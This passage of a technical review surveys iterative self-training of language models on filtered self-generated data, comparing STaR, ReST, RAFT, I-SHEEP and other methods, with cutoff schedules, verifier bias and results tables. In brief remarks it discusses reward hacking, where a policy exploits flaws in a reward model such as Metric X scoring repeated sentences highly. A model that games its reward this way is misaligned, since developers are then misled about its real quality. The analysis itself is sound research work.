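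Each round shrinks the error left by earlier rounds, so a mistake in the first round has almost disappeared by the end, but a mistake in the last round remains. The best plan therefore saves most of the data for late rounds. If the number of samples kept is limited but the number generated is not, the number kept in round t should be proportional to (1 + σ²/κ²)^t.

With σ² = κ² = 1, the best plan doubles the number of kept samples from one round to the next. The table compares three ways of dividing 1,500 kept samples among four rounds.

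| Samples kept in each round | Variance of the final mean |
| --- | --- |
| 100, 200, 400, 800 | 0.0012 |
| 375, 375, 375, 375 | 0.0018 |
| 800, 400, 200, 100 | 0.0057 |

Equal rounds give a variance about 50% higher than doubling, and halving gives one nearly five times as high as doubling. The number of rounds also matters. If the mean starts at 1, all three plans leave it about 0.06 from zero on average, which is more than the typical random error under doubling (0.03). Spreading the same 1,500 samples over five doubling rounds would more than halve the total squared error.

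The growth also has to come mainly from generating more samples, because the best plan in this example needs eight times as many kept samples in the fourth round as in the first, while the acceptance rate rises only from 55% to at most 71%.

Yang and colleagues then prove more general results for policies trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters in small steps. If every round keeps n samples, there is at least a one in four chance that the final reward falls short of the best possible by an amount proportional to 1/√n, however many rounds the developer runs. Quadrupling n halves this shortfall, so a constant plan can come close if n is large. Plans that keep increasing n can get as close to the best reward as the developer wants. In the worst case, halving the shortfall takes about 4 times the resources under exponential growth and 16 times under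 linear growth.

The experiments tested these plans on images and mathematics. In the image experiment, a diffusion model, which creates pictures by removing noise step by step, cleaned up noisy handwritten digits. The reward was based on PSNR, a measure of how closely the result matched the original image. At the lower noise level, exponential growth reached a PSNR of 44.84, compared with 44.64 for the best linear plan and 44.18 for the best constant one. At the higher noise level, the best linear plan did slightly better than exponential growth, with 40.26 compared with 40.14.

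The mathematics experiment trained Llama-3-8B on GSM-Symbolic, which generates new versions of grade-school problems from templates. The filter kept solutions with the right final answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the standard problems and on two harder versions with extra clauses.

| Plan | Standard | One extra clause | Two extra clauses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 55.6 | 35.0 | 15.7 |
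| Best constant plan | 64.0 | 41.7 | 18.8 |
| Best linear plan | 64.2 | 40.8 | 19.2 |
| Exponential growth | 65.7 | 47.3 | 20.7 |

The exponential plan kept 2,560 solutions in the first round and doubled that number every round, while the best constant plan kept 25,600 every round. The exponential plan was far ahead only on the problems with one extra clause.

The comparison also favours exponential growth somewhat, because Yang and colleagues chose its settings after trying several. It does not isolate the effect of growth either, because the plans differed in how often the policy generated fresh solutions. Training lasted about 1,000 steps of 256 solutions, enough for ten rounds of the best constant plan but only six or seven doubling rounds. A plan that grew linearly at first and switched to exponential growth when progress stopped did about as well as exponential growth throughout.

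### A verifier with a mistaken belief

More data can't correct a verifier that is consistently wrong. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study this problem in linear regression, where the aim is to find the true weights in a model that predicts a number y as a weighted sum of inputs x plus random noise. The verifier is built on the assumption that the true weights lie within a distance r of some centre. It can only accept or reject a generated pair of x and y, and it accepts the pair if y is close enough to the value predicted by using the centre as the weights. A smaller r makes the verifier stricter, and the distance between its centre and the true weights is its bias.

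The simplest version of the problem is estimating a single mean. Suppose the true mean is 0, the noise has standard deviation 1, and the first estimate comes from 100 real observations, so its expected squared error is 0.010. The policy then generates unlimited new values around this estimate, the verifier keeps those within 1 of its own centre, and their average becomes the new estimate.

If the verifier's centre is also 0, the squared error falls to about 0.0008, because the filter pulls the estimate toward the right value. If the centre is off by 0.1, the error still falls, to 0.006, but if it is off by 0.2, the error rises to 0.021. Filtering reduces the random error in the estimate but adds the verifier's bias, so it helps only if it removes more error than it adds.

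A looser filter adds less bias in one round. With the centre still off by 0.2, accepting all values within 2 of the centre reduces the error slightly, from 0.010 to 0.008, whereas the stricter filter more than doubled the original error.

Repeating the round removes this advantage. Yi and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the verifier's centre if the number of kept samples keeps growing. Strictness affects only the speed of convergence. In the example, the stricter filter closes 90% of the distance to the centre in about two rounds, while the looser one takes nine. A slightly biased verifier can therefore improve the policy at first and later make it worse.

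Repeating the same filter keeps moving the estimate because the policy can't fit the kept samples exactly. It always produces a normal distribution with the same spread, so some new values fall outside the accepted range in every round.

The filter in this example has both an upper and a lower limit, whereas a reward cutoff normally has only a lower one. For one-sided filters, Yi and colleagues prove that the estimate keeps moving and eventually passes any bound. With a fixed cutoff, however, it soon moves very slowly. Once the mean is three standard deviations past the cutoff, almost every sample passes, and another round moves the mean by only about 0.004 standard deviations.

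Yi and colleagues tested their theory on a variational autoencoder, a small image generator, starting with only 500 real handwritten digits. The verifier was a second network trained to tell real digits from generated ones. In each of 40 rounds, they kept the 10% of generated images of each digit that the verifier rated most real. They measured quality with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, with lower scores being better. The best filtered run reached 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Its verifier had been trained on those 60,000 images, so the filter gave the generator indirect access to far more real data than it started with. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, quality plateaued early or declined.

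A second measure, based on the probability that the generator assigns to real images, improved for 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened. Yi and colleagues ran three versions in which the training set grew by 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 images per round. Faster growth sped up the early improvement, but after 50 rounds all three scored about 111, against 92 for the generator trained on all the real images (lower is better). Extra samples reduce random error but not the verifier's bias, so this is consistent with the results in *Spend Wisely*, which assume that the reward is correct on average.

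Yi and colleagues also trained SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, to summarise news articles, using a filter that kept the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Over 15 rounds, the score on test articles rose and then levelled off. Without filtering, it stayed near its starting value. The score measured the same word overlap as the filter, so this experiment couldn't show whether the model was drifting toward a verifier's errors.

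### When a stricter cutoff raises the error

Sheen and Zhou (2026) report in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* that strict filtering can backfire even with a perfect verifier. They also use linear regression. A policy with d weights, estimated from n real observations, typically makes prediction errors of about √(d/n). It generates m answers with added noise of standard deviation σ, and the verifier accepts those within δ of the correct value, so a smaller δ is a stricter cutoff.

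Suppose first that training updates all the weights, that δ is smaller than the policy's initial error, and that σ is larger. Up to constant factors, the remaining squared prediction error is then

(d/n)·(δ/σ)⁴ + d·δ·σ/m.

The part with n is what remains of the initial error, and the part with m comes from noise in the accepted answers. Both fall as the cutoff gets stricter, as long as enough answers still pass. Halving δ halves the number of accepted answers but also cuts their squared errors to a quarter, so the policy improves overall.

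The result changes if training updates only s of the d weights and leaves the others at their old values. Developers often do something similar to save memory, training only a small part of a language model's parameters. The errors in the frozen weights act as extra noise when training fits the others. A stricter cutoff doesn't remove this noise and leaves fewer answers to average it out. The error gains another term, s·σ·(d−s)/(m·n·δ), which doubles when δ halves. The frozen weights also leave an error that no choice of cutoff can remove.

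As the cutoff tightens, the error therefore falls and then rises. Sheen and Zhou confirmed this U-shaped curve in a simulation with 20 weights, 10 of them frozen, 2,000 real observations and three million generated answers. The sampling noise and the noise from the frozen weights contribute about equally when δ is near √((d−s)/n), which is 0.07 in this simulation.

Sampling noise also has a best level, even when training updates every weight. With d = 20, n = 2,000, m = 3,000,000, δ = 0.05 and the unknown constants set to 1, the formula gives an error of 0.0006 at σ = 0.1, 0.0000004 at σ = 1 and 0.0000017 at σ = 5. Noise helps because it sometimes cancels the policy's error, and the verifier selects the answers where it does, but with too much noise the verifier accepts few answers.

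With too little sampling noise, the policy's answers rarely differ from its best guess, so the verifier mostly accepts answers to questions the policy could already answer well. If σ is smaller than δ, and δ is smaller than the initial error, even a strict filter doesn't reduce that error much. Sheen and Zhou compare σ to a language model's sampling temperature. By this analogy, strictness depends on the ratio of the cutoff to the sampling noise, so a developer who lowers the temperature without changing the cutoff in effect loosens the filter.

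Sheen and Zhou extend the analysis to repeated rounds that update all the weights. If δ is small enough compared with σ, each round removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining initial error, so that error shrinks geometrically. If δ is large compared with σ, the initial error can't shrink quickly. Under Yi and colleagues' formulas for estimating a single mean with an unbiased verifier, each round leaves about 8% of the error if the filter accepts values within half a standard deviation of the centre, and 77% if it accepts values within two standard deviations.

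### Cutoffs that change between rounds

The proved results about schedules cover changes in question difficulty and training set size, with the filter held fixed. The results about cutoffs describe the effect of a given level of strictness, so any conclusion about raising or lowering the cutoff over time is an extrapolation.

In the earlier example, the guarantee from Liu and colleagues was better for the weak policy at a cutoff of 0.7 than at 0.9. Suppose the policy improves until the cutoff of 0.9 accepts 50% of its answers overall and 30% on the hardest questions. The guarantee at 0.9 is then 0.81, while the guarantee at 0.7 can never exceed 0.7. This favours raising the cutoff once enough answers can pass the higher one. However, the guarantee applies to the score that the filter uses, so it doesn't account for reward hacking. It also understates what a low cutoff can achieve, because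 it counts every kept answer as if it only just passed.

The model in Yi and colleagues also gives some support to tightening the filter. Suppose one round accepts values within 1 of the verifier's centre, another accepts values within 2, and the policy starts at a distance of 1 from the centre. With unlimited samples, the order hardly matters, since the remaining distance is 0.20 if the stricter round comes last and 0.21 if it comes first. With limited samples, the random error in the final estimate has about half the variance if the stricter round comes last. This is because, as in *Spend Wisely*, errors from the last round persist, and in this model a stricter filter produces smaller errors.

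A moving cutoff also avoids the slowdown of a fixed one-sided filter. If each round keeps the top half of the current samples, the mean moves by 0.80 standard deviations every time. If the score is a poor proxy, though, the policy moves in the wrong direction just as fast.

The same models support relaxing the filter once the policy becomes more accurate than the verifier. After that point, every filtered round moves the policy toward the verifier's mistakes, and a looser filter slows this drift. Stopping would be better, but the developer would need an independent measure of quality to know when to stop.

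It is uncertain how much of this carries over to language models. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that regression assumes a single correct set of weights, whereas natural language may have no single true model. Errors in regression are also distances, so a number that is slightly too high and one that is slightly too low average out to something close to the truth. Training on noisy accepted answers can correct a policy in this way, but averaging two flawed proofs doesn't produce a valid one. If a language model gains from a higher temperature, the more likely reason is that the model occasionally finds a correct solution it would otherwise have missed.

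## Experiments that keep the same filter in every round

Changing the filter between rounds is worthwhile only if it works better than keeping it fixed. Fixed filters have improved language models in many experiments since 2022, although the gains usually shrink after a few rounds.

### Keeping correct answers

In the 2022 STaR experiments, Zelikman and colleagues trained GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, until its accuracy stopped rising. They ran the method with and without hints, which give the model the correct answer to a problem it got wrong.

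The table shows accuracy in per cent on held-out questions from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, and from GSM8K.

| Training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (worked examples in the prompt) | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Correct answers without reasoning | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA after fine-tuning on answers alone. The GSM8K results took 36 rounds without hints and ten more with them. After the 36 rounds without hints, the training set still covered only 25% of the training problems.

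On addition problems, the fixed filter produced an easy-to-hard curriculum by itself. Without hints, GPT-J generally did badly on sums of a given length until it did well on sums one digit shorter. With hints, it learned several lengths at once. Its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% in a single round. After 16 rounds, its accuracy over all lengths reached 89.5%, compared with 76.3% from training on answers without reasoning.

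An answer check lets some lucky guesses through, but they make up a smaller share of the training data as the policy improves, even though the filter stays the same. CommonsenseQA offers five choices, so a random guess is right 20% of the time. Suppose GPT-J either knew the answer or guessed at random. At its starting accuracy of 36.6%, about 43% of the answers that passed would be lucky guesses. At 68.8% accuracy, the share would be about 11%.

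Zelikman and colleagues also tried replacing hints with sampling at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7. This made the models worse because more of the correct answers came with wrong reasoning. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as its main iterative baseline, notes that STaR's focus on accuracy often harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

ReST-EM applied the same kind of filter to stronger models in 2023. Singh and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2 models on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. In each round they drew 32 answers per mathematics problem or 64 per programming problem, at a temperature of 0.7, and trained on at most ten correct answers per problem.

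The cap of ten limits how much easy problems dominate the training set. In the earlier example, the easy prompt has a 90% pass rate and the hard one 10%, so in 32 tries each, the policy writes about 29 correct answers to the easy prompt and 3 to the hard one. The cap reduces the easy prompt's share of the training data from 90% to about 76%. Once the pass rates reach 95% and 30%, the easy prompt's share is about 53% with the cap and 76% without it. A fixed cap therefore shifts training toward harder problems faster than the answer check does alone.

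ReST-EM raised accuracy on the MATH test problems by 5.9 points for PaLM 2-S and 6.3 points for the larger PaLM 2-L. PaLM 2-L reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. On APPS, most of the improvement came in the first round, and further rounds made the models worse.

More recently, Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, kept both the filter and the size of the training set constant. In each round, the model wrote ten solutions to every GSM8K training problem. The researchers kept at most one correct solution per problem and picked 2,000 of these at random. Each round continued from the latest model and used only new solutions. The table shows accuracy in per cent for two of Google's open Gemma models.

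| Round | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 41.9 | 66.4 |
| 1 | 52.5 | 81.1 |
| 2 | 56.0 | 82.3 |
| 3 | 56.9 | 82.4 |
| 4 | 57.6 | – |

The first round accounts for about two thirds of the smaller model's gain and over 90% of the larger one's. The test had only 500 questions, so the last gains of a point or less could be due to chance. Llama-70B, a much larger model from Meta, went from 78.6% to 91.5% in a single round with 6,000 solutions. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Gemma-2-9B's score rose from 5.1% to 7.9% over three rounds, but Gemma-2-2B's rose only from 0.9% to 1.1% over four.

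### Several rounds or one large batch

Since the filter doesn't change, a developer could generate all the data at once and train on it in a single round. Three experiments compared this with training in three smaller rounds, and the smaller rounds worked better each time.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used I-SHEEP, a method that needs no answer key. A model wrote its own tasks and answers, starting from 175 human-written examples, and scored each pair from 1 to 10. They then fine-tuned the original model on the pairs that met a cutoff of 8. Their main test was IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

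| Experiment | One large round | Three smaller rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReST-EM, PaLM 2-L on MATH | 40.3 | 41.9 |
| Think, Prune, Train, Gemma-2-2B on GSM8K | 51.6 | 56.9 |
| I-SHEEP, Qwen-1.5-72B on IFEval | 50.2 | 54.3 |

ReST-EM and I-SHEEP each generated the same total number of answers in both columns. Think, Prune, Train used a total of 6,000 training examples in each column.

The ReST-EM difference is small enough to be due to chance. When Singh and colleagues varied the number of training questions, 4,000 questions gave a slightly worse model than 2,000. They suspected random variation between training runs but lacked the resources to repeat them. Three quite different methods agree, which is stronger evidence than any single comparison. New batches probably help because an improved policy solves some problems that the original policy couldn't, so they contain correct answers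 that a larger first batch would have missed.

It also matters which model each round fine-tunes. On APPS, Singh and colleagues got similar accuracy from restarting from the original model and from continuing with the latest one. On HumanEval, a programming test they hadn't trained for, restarting was substantially better. In I-SHEEP, restarting gave 54.3% on IFEval after three rounds, against 51.8% for continuing. Restarting but training on the data from all three rounds gave only 48.3%, even though this was the largest training set. The early data came from weaker models, whose errors may have outweighed the benefit of more examples.

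### Why the gains level off

One cause is overfitting, in which a model learns the training problems better than the skill they are meant to teach. In the ReST-EM experiments, accuracy on the training problems kept rising by about the same amount each round, but after the first round, test accuracy barely rose on MATH and fell on APPS. Singh and colleagues suspect that APPS suffered more because it has about a third as many problems. More problems might help, but a stricter answer check wouldn't, because the answers are already correct.

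A second cause is the loss of variety from training only on correct answers. Xiong and colleagues saw this in a much longer run of RAFT++, a variant of RAFT. Each round used four answers to each of 1,024 prompts. Progress slowed noticeably after about 100 rounds, as the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is, settled at a low level. Repeated problems can't explain the slowdown, because by then the policy had seen at most about 102,000 prompts from a collection of 860,000 problems.

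Model size also affects how many rounds a model keeps improving with a fixed filter. In I-SHEEP, the Qwen models with 1.8 to 14 billion parameters improved on IFEval for two rounds, the 32-billion model for three and the 72-billion model for five. Liang and colleagues relate this to the models' ability to judge their own answers, though larger models also write better answers.

Some of these models became worse at other tasks during training. The 7-billion model's score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 51.0% to 40.5% over three rounds. The 72-billion model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, dropped from 7.97 to 5.45 out of 10 in the fourth round. The model's answers to follow-up questions had become much worse, probably because every training example was a single question and answer. The filter scored each pair separately, so it couldn't detect the decline.

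### Keeping the best of each group

RAFT, BOND and the method in *Faster WIND* all move the policy toward the best of its own answers in every round, so the standard keeps rising even if the developer never changes the number of samples. This makes reward hacking a concern, since the reward model has to pick out the best of an increasingly good set of answers. Dong and colleagues argue that RAFT makes hacking easier to catch, because the developer can inspect the selected answers before training on them. Inspection should catch obvious tricks such as repeated phrases, but it is less likely to catch subtle errors in confident answers, especially if the inspectors are no better at spotting them than the people who labelled the reward model's training data.

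### Comparisons with online reinforcement learning

In 2025, Xiong and colleagues compared RAFT with several online reinforcement learning methods on mathematics. They used an answer check instead of a reward model, so RAFT kept every correct answer and discarded the rest. They tuned each method separately. The table shows average accuracy in per cent across three sets of test problems.

| Method | Use of wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
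| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | none | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | none | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | made less likely | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | made less likely | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | made less likely | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | made less likely, except where all answers were wrong | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ uses the same filter as RAFT but changes how it trains on the filtered answers. Training takes more than one step on each batch, so by the later steps the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers. RAFT++ corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the answer was written. It also stops raising a token's probability once this ratio passes a limit. Weighting without the limit did worse than plain RAFT, but using both added 3.8 points for Qwen, nearly the whole gap between RAFT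 and GRPO.

To slow the loss of entropy in RAFT++, Xiong and colleagues raised the limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 for the Llama model. This kept the entropy steadier and improved the later stages of training, so at least part of the levelling off could be fixed without changing the filter.

They also examined why GRPO beats Reinforce, the simplest of the online methods. Most of the difference came from prompts on which all four answers were wrong. Reinforce trains on these prompts but GRPO does not, because no answer scores above or below the group's average. Removing them from Reinforce gave the largest improvement of any change they tried. Removing the prompts with four correct answers had little effect on accuracy.

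Reinforce-Rej removes prompts whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong. This filter is also fixed, though it selects prompts instead of answers. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, four answers include both right and wrong ones with probability 1 − p⁴ − (1−p)⁴. That probability is 34% for a pass rate of 10%, 88% for a pass rate of 50% and 19% for a pass rate of 95%. As the policy improves, easy prompts drop out and harder ones replace them without any schedule.

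### Where to set the cutoff

When samples receive a graded score, the cutoff level might matter a great deal, but few experiments have varied it alone.

Liang and colleagues tried several cutoffs on I-SHEEP's 10-point scale. After three rounds, higher cutoffs tended to give better results. They chose 8, partly because the model was still improving strongly between the second and third rounds. They considered anything from 6 to 9 workable, so the exact cutoff seems to matter fairly little.

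The choice of what to score made a clearer difference. The table shows the percentage of instructions that Qwen-1.5-72B followed on IFEval after each round.

| Filter | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No self-score | 47.6 | 48.8 | 48.9 |
| Score for quality | 48.2 | 49.0 | 51.4 |
| Score for following the instruction | 47.7 | 52.8 | 51.7 |
| Both scores | 48.2 | 49.3 | 54.1 |
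| Text the model finds predictable | 49.2 | 46.6 | 45.9 |

Filtering on both scores made almost no difference in the first two rounds but added about five points in the third, so a one-round experiment would have missed the benefit. The last filter kept text that the model itself assigned a fairly high probability, and accuracy fell in each later round. This fits the theory of loops that use the model's own probability as the score.

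An experiment with program code suggests that the best cutoff depends on the goal. Costello and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B for one round on 1,000 of its own CodeContests programs. When they required a program to pass every test, the model later solved 0.84% of problems on the first try and 7.1% within 50 tries. When they required a program to pass only one test, the model solved fewer problems on the first try (0.70%) but more within 50 tries (8.6%). However, there were only 140 problems, so the difference within 50 tries is just two problems (12 against 10).

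*GRAM-R2* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) varied the share of samples that the filter kept. The researchers trained a reward model, which reads a prompt and two responses, reasons about them in writing, and picks the better one. After initial training on a million labelled comparisons, the model went through three rounds of self-training. In each round it judged 750,000 new, unlabelled comparisons. The researchers kept the 500,000 judgements in which the model was most confident, had a second model write the reasoning for them, and added them to the training data.

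Keeping 500,000 samples gave better results on both benchmarks than keeping 300,000 or 700,000. The paper explains this as a trade-off in which the smaller set has too little information and the larger one has too many wrong judgements. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it.

### Separating quality from quantity

When Wang and colleagues cut the training set from 700,000 judgements to 300,000, several things changed at once, and any of them could have affected the result. The average confidence of the judgements rose. The model also trained for fewer steps, because it was trained on the data in a single pass. The remaining comparisons were probably easier and less varied too, since a model tends to be confident about easy cases.

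A control with random selection would separate some of them. The developer would draw 300,000, 500,000 and 700,000 judgements at random from the same 750,000, train on each set in the same way, and compare the results with those of the confident sets. The table uses invented numbers to show what the sets might contain if 80% of all the judgements were right.

| Judgements kept | Most confident: right | Most confident: wrong | Random: right | Random: wrong |
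| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300,000 | 285,000 | 15,000 | 240,000 | 60,000 |
| 500,000 | 450,000 | 50,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| 700,000 | 580,000 | 120,000 | 560,000 | 140,000 |

Comparing the two sets of 300,000 would show whether selecting by confidence helps when the amount of data is equal. Comparing the three random sets would show the effect of quantity at constant quality. If results kept improving up to 700,000 with the random sets but peaked at 500,000 with the confident sets, the extra low-confidence judgements would have caused the decline. If the random sets also did best at 500,000, the cause would have to be something else, such as too much self-generated data relative to the labelled data.

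Wang and colleagues report no such control. In a separate experiment, they varied the total training data from zero to 2.5 million examples, and accuracy generally improved with more data. This makes quantity alone a less likely cause of the decline at 700,000, but the experiment mixed labelled and self-labelled examples in different proportions.

Costello and colleagues compared equal-sized sets of filtered and unfiltered solutions. The table shows Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on GSM8K, in per cent, after one round of training. Its accuracy before training was 41.9%.

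| Source of the solutions | 2,000 solutions | 6,000 solutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own, correct only | 52.5 | 51.6 |
| Its own, unfiltered | 45.1 | 44.6 |
| Written by people | 45.5 | 44.0 |

Filtering adds about seven points at either dataset size, while tripling the amount of data adds nothing. Training on unfiltered solutions also improved the model by about three points, so roughly 30% of the first round's gain didn't depend on the filter. Some of that 30% may come from better formatting, since answers counted as correct only if they had the expected format. Comparing a model trained on filtered solutions with only the untrained model will therefore overstate the filter's contribution.

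Even with this control, the filtered set contains easier problems as well as more accurate solutions, because removing wrong solutions also removes the problems that the model never solved. To isolate the effect of correctness, the developer would use the same problems in both sets, with a correct solution to each problem in one set and a randomly chosen solution in the other.

The I-SHEEP run without self-scores is a similar control over several rounds. Liang and colleagues trained on at most 3,000 examples per round, out of about 10,000 generated. If at least 3,000 pairs passed the cutoff, the filtered and unfiltered models trained on equal amounts of data, and the five-point advantage in the third round reflects better selection. The same condition applies to their comparison of cutoffs. If a cutoff of 9 left only 1,000 pairs, for example, it would have changed the quantity of data as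 well as the quality. The paper doesn't give the number of pairs that passed each cutoff.

A comparison of cutoff schedules should match the number of training answers in every round. Suppose a rising cutoff keeps 5,000 answers in the first round, 3,000 in the second and 1,000 in the third, and beats a fixed cutoff that keeps 5,000 each time. The advantage might come from the better answers or from training less in the later rounds, when the model is more likely to overfit. To find out, the developer could keep the cutoff fixed and randomly discard accepted answers until 5,000, 3,000 and 1,000 remain. If this did as well as the rising cutoff, the higher standard would not explain the advantage.

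## Experiments that raise the cutoff

ReST, the standard example of a rising cutoff, raises the cutoff on a batch of answers that the policy has already generated. Its results are therefore evidence about how to use one batch, and only indirect evidence about how strict a filter should be as the policy improves. Later methods raise the cutoff on fresh samples.

### How ReST raises the cutoff

In 2023, Gulcehre and colleagues trained small translation models on human translations, then began the loop. In the Grow step, the policy generated many translations of each source sentence at a temperature of 0.8, which gave a broad range of scores. Metric X, a reward model, scored each translation against the source sentence, without a human translation for comparison. The team rescaled these scores to run from 0 to 1.

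The run on IWSLT 2014, a German–English dataset, used all five cutoffs, from 0.7 to 0.99, with one Improve step for each. The run on WMT 2020 (Chinese–English) had four steps, and the run on a private English–Chinese dataset of web text had two. These shorter runs skipped the lower cutoffs, so the two-step run used only 0.95 and 0.99.

The first cutoff is above the pool's average reward, so every kept translation scores above that average, and a policy that reproduces them will too. This rule is stricter than necessary in the ideal case, because any cutoff that removes some of the worst translations raises the average.

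Gulcehre and colleagues ran 500,000 updates per step, lowering the learning rate (which sets the size of the updates) from one step to the next. At each step they kept the saved version of the policy with the highest Metric X score.

The pool contained few human translations to keep the policy from drifting. On IWSLT, the policy generated 100 translations per source sentence, or 16 million, so human translations made up about 1% of the pool, and they too had to pass the cutoff. This share is far below what Ferbach and colleagues' proof of a limit on drift requires. However, drift had little time to build up in ReST because the experiments used at most two Grow steps.

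Gulcehre and colleagues also tried setting a separate cutoff for each source sentence, to avoid losing the hardest ones. One version sets the cutoff at γ × (highest score) + (1 − γ) × (average score) and raises γ at each step. The first eight answers about the train have an average score of 0.64 and a maximum of 0.92. A γ of 0.25 gives a cutoff of 0.71 and keeps four of them, while a γ of 0.6 gives 0.81 and keeps two. In the experiments, separate cutoffs gave results similar to those with a single cutoff.

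### Translation results

The table shows average Metric X rewards on IWSLT, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Average reward |
| --- | --- |
| Human translations only | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Second Grow step, three Improve steps | 83.1 |
| Online reinforcement learning (PPO) | 71.6 |

Training on the unfiltered pool added only one point, so most of the gain came during the filtered steps. The second Grow step added 5.3 points on IWSLT but only 0.8 on the web dataset.

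PPO generated 24 million distinct samples, compared with 16 million for ReST with one Grow step. PPO's BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a human translation, fell by nearly 8 points, a possible sign of reward hacking. ReST's BLEU score didn't change, which is reassuring but doesn't confirm the improvement in its Metric X score. BLEU can miss real improvements because a good translation scores poorly if it uses different words from the human one.

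After ReST training, the policy's samples also still varied enough for best-of-n sampling to help at deployment. The best ReST policy needed fewer than ten samples per sentence to match the reward that the supervised policy reached with 200. With 200 samples, a policy trained with three Improve steps reached the maximum reward, scoring above the human translations in the dataset. Metric X can't measure improvement beyond that maximum, so raising the cutoff further can't select better samples.

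### Human ratings

Gulcehre and colleagues also showed people a source sentence with two translations, one from the supervised policy and one from a ReST policy, and asked them to score each from 0 to 6. Every version of ReST scored significantly higher than the supervised policy, but the human ranking of the versions didn't match the reward ranking. Raters scored one Grow step highest, even though a second step raised the reward further.

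A version of ReST with a KL penalty received high human ratings, although plain imitation of the kept samples gave higher Metric X rewards. "Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling" attributes this mismatch to Metric X becoming less reliable as the policy moved away from the translations it started with.

Metric X had known weaknesses before training began. Repeating the sentence sometimes raised a translation's score. Its scores also varied much more among translations that people rated 3 or lower than among better ones. Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that Metric X was trained mostly on good translations.

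This uneven reliability matters for a rising cutoff. In an invented example, 80% of translations are good and 20% are poor, and the scores in each group are normally distributed. The good translations' scores average 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the poor translations' scores average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.20.

| Cutoff | Good translations kept | Poor translations kept | Poor share of the kept set |
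| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 84% | 16% | 4.5% |
| 0.90 | 16% | 6.7% | 9.5% |
| 0.95 | 2.3% | 4.0% | 31% |

Raising the cutoff makes the kept set worse here, because poor translations score above 0.95 more often than good ones do. A developer who tracked only the average reward of the kept set would still see steady improvement.

Gulcehre and colleagues suggest, as future work, retraining the reward model between Grow steps on human ratings of the latest policy's translations. This would address the cause directly, but it would bring back some of the human labour that the loop is meant to save.

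### Higher standards or more training

Gulcehre and colleagues conclude that several Improve steps with a rising cutoff work better than RAFT's single step per batch. However, each additional step adds training as well as raising the cutoff. Four steps allow two million updates, compared with 500,000 for one.

Selecting among saved versions adds a smaller bias. Metric X is used both to pick the best version at each step and to measure the final result, so longer training gives more chances to find a version that happens to score well on it. Rewards on separate test sentences followed the same trends, so luck on particular sentences is an unlikely explanation, but those rewards also came from Metric X.

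A proper control would train at a cutoff of 0.99 from the start, with the same number of updates and the same falling learning rate. Gulcehre and colleagues describe no such run. Their closest evidence comes from keeping only the top-scoring translations of each source sentence. The reward rose as they kept a smaller share, with little further gain below 10%. In runs with only one Improve step, a stricter cutoff also gave a substantially higher reward. So the strict final cutoffs would probably produce part of the rising sequence's gain even without the looser ones before them.

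The final reward also depended strongly on the number of Improve steps and on where the cutoffs started. This shows that the choice of schedule matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of raising the cutoff from the effects of longer training and a stricter final filter.

In the ideal case, the looser steps would make no difference to the final policy, so they can help only because real training is imperfect. One plausible explanation is that the policy first learns from a large and varied set, then makes small adjustments on a few thousand or a few million top translations, with less risk of overfitting than if it had trained on those alone. If so, ReST's rising cutoff is a way to make better use of limited data, and a developer who can easily generate more top-scoring samples has less need for it.

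### Raising the cutoff on fresh samples

In *Align-SLM*, Lin, Shivakumar and colleagues (2024) raised their cutoffs between rounds. They trained TWIST, a language model that works directly with speech and continues a spoken prompt of about three seconds. The model generated five continuations for each prompt. A speech recogniser transcribed them, and Mistral 7B, a text model, scored each transcript from 1 to 5 for how likely and meaningful it was.

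The training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers by making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Unlike ReST, DPO also uses poor samples, so the filter needs two cutoffs. In the first round, a continuation needed a score of at least 3 to count as chosen and at most 1 to count as rejected. The cutoffs rose to 4 and 2 in the second round and to 5 and 3 in the third. A continuation that scored 3 was therefore a chosen example in the first round, unused in the second and a rejected example in the third. In every round, a separate check also labeled continuations with too many repeated phrases as rejected examples.

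The table shows percentage accuracy on T-StoryCloze, a test in which the model must choose the right one of two endings to a short spoken story. Random guessing would give 50%. The larger prompt set adds about 673,000 recordings to the 247,000 in LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings.

| Model and prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Pairs in round 1 | Pairs in round 2 |
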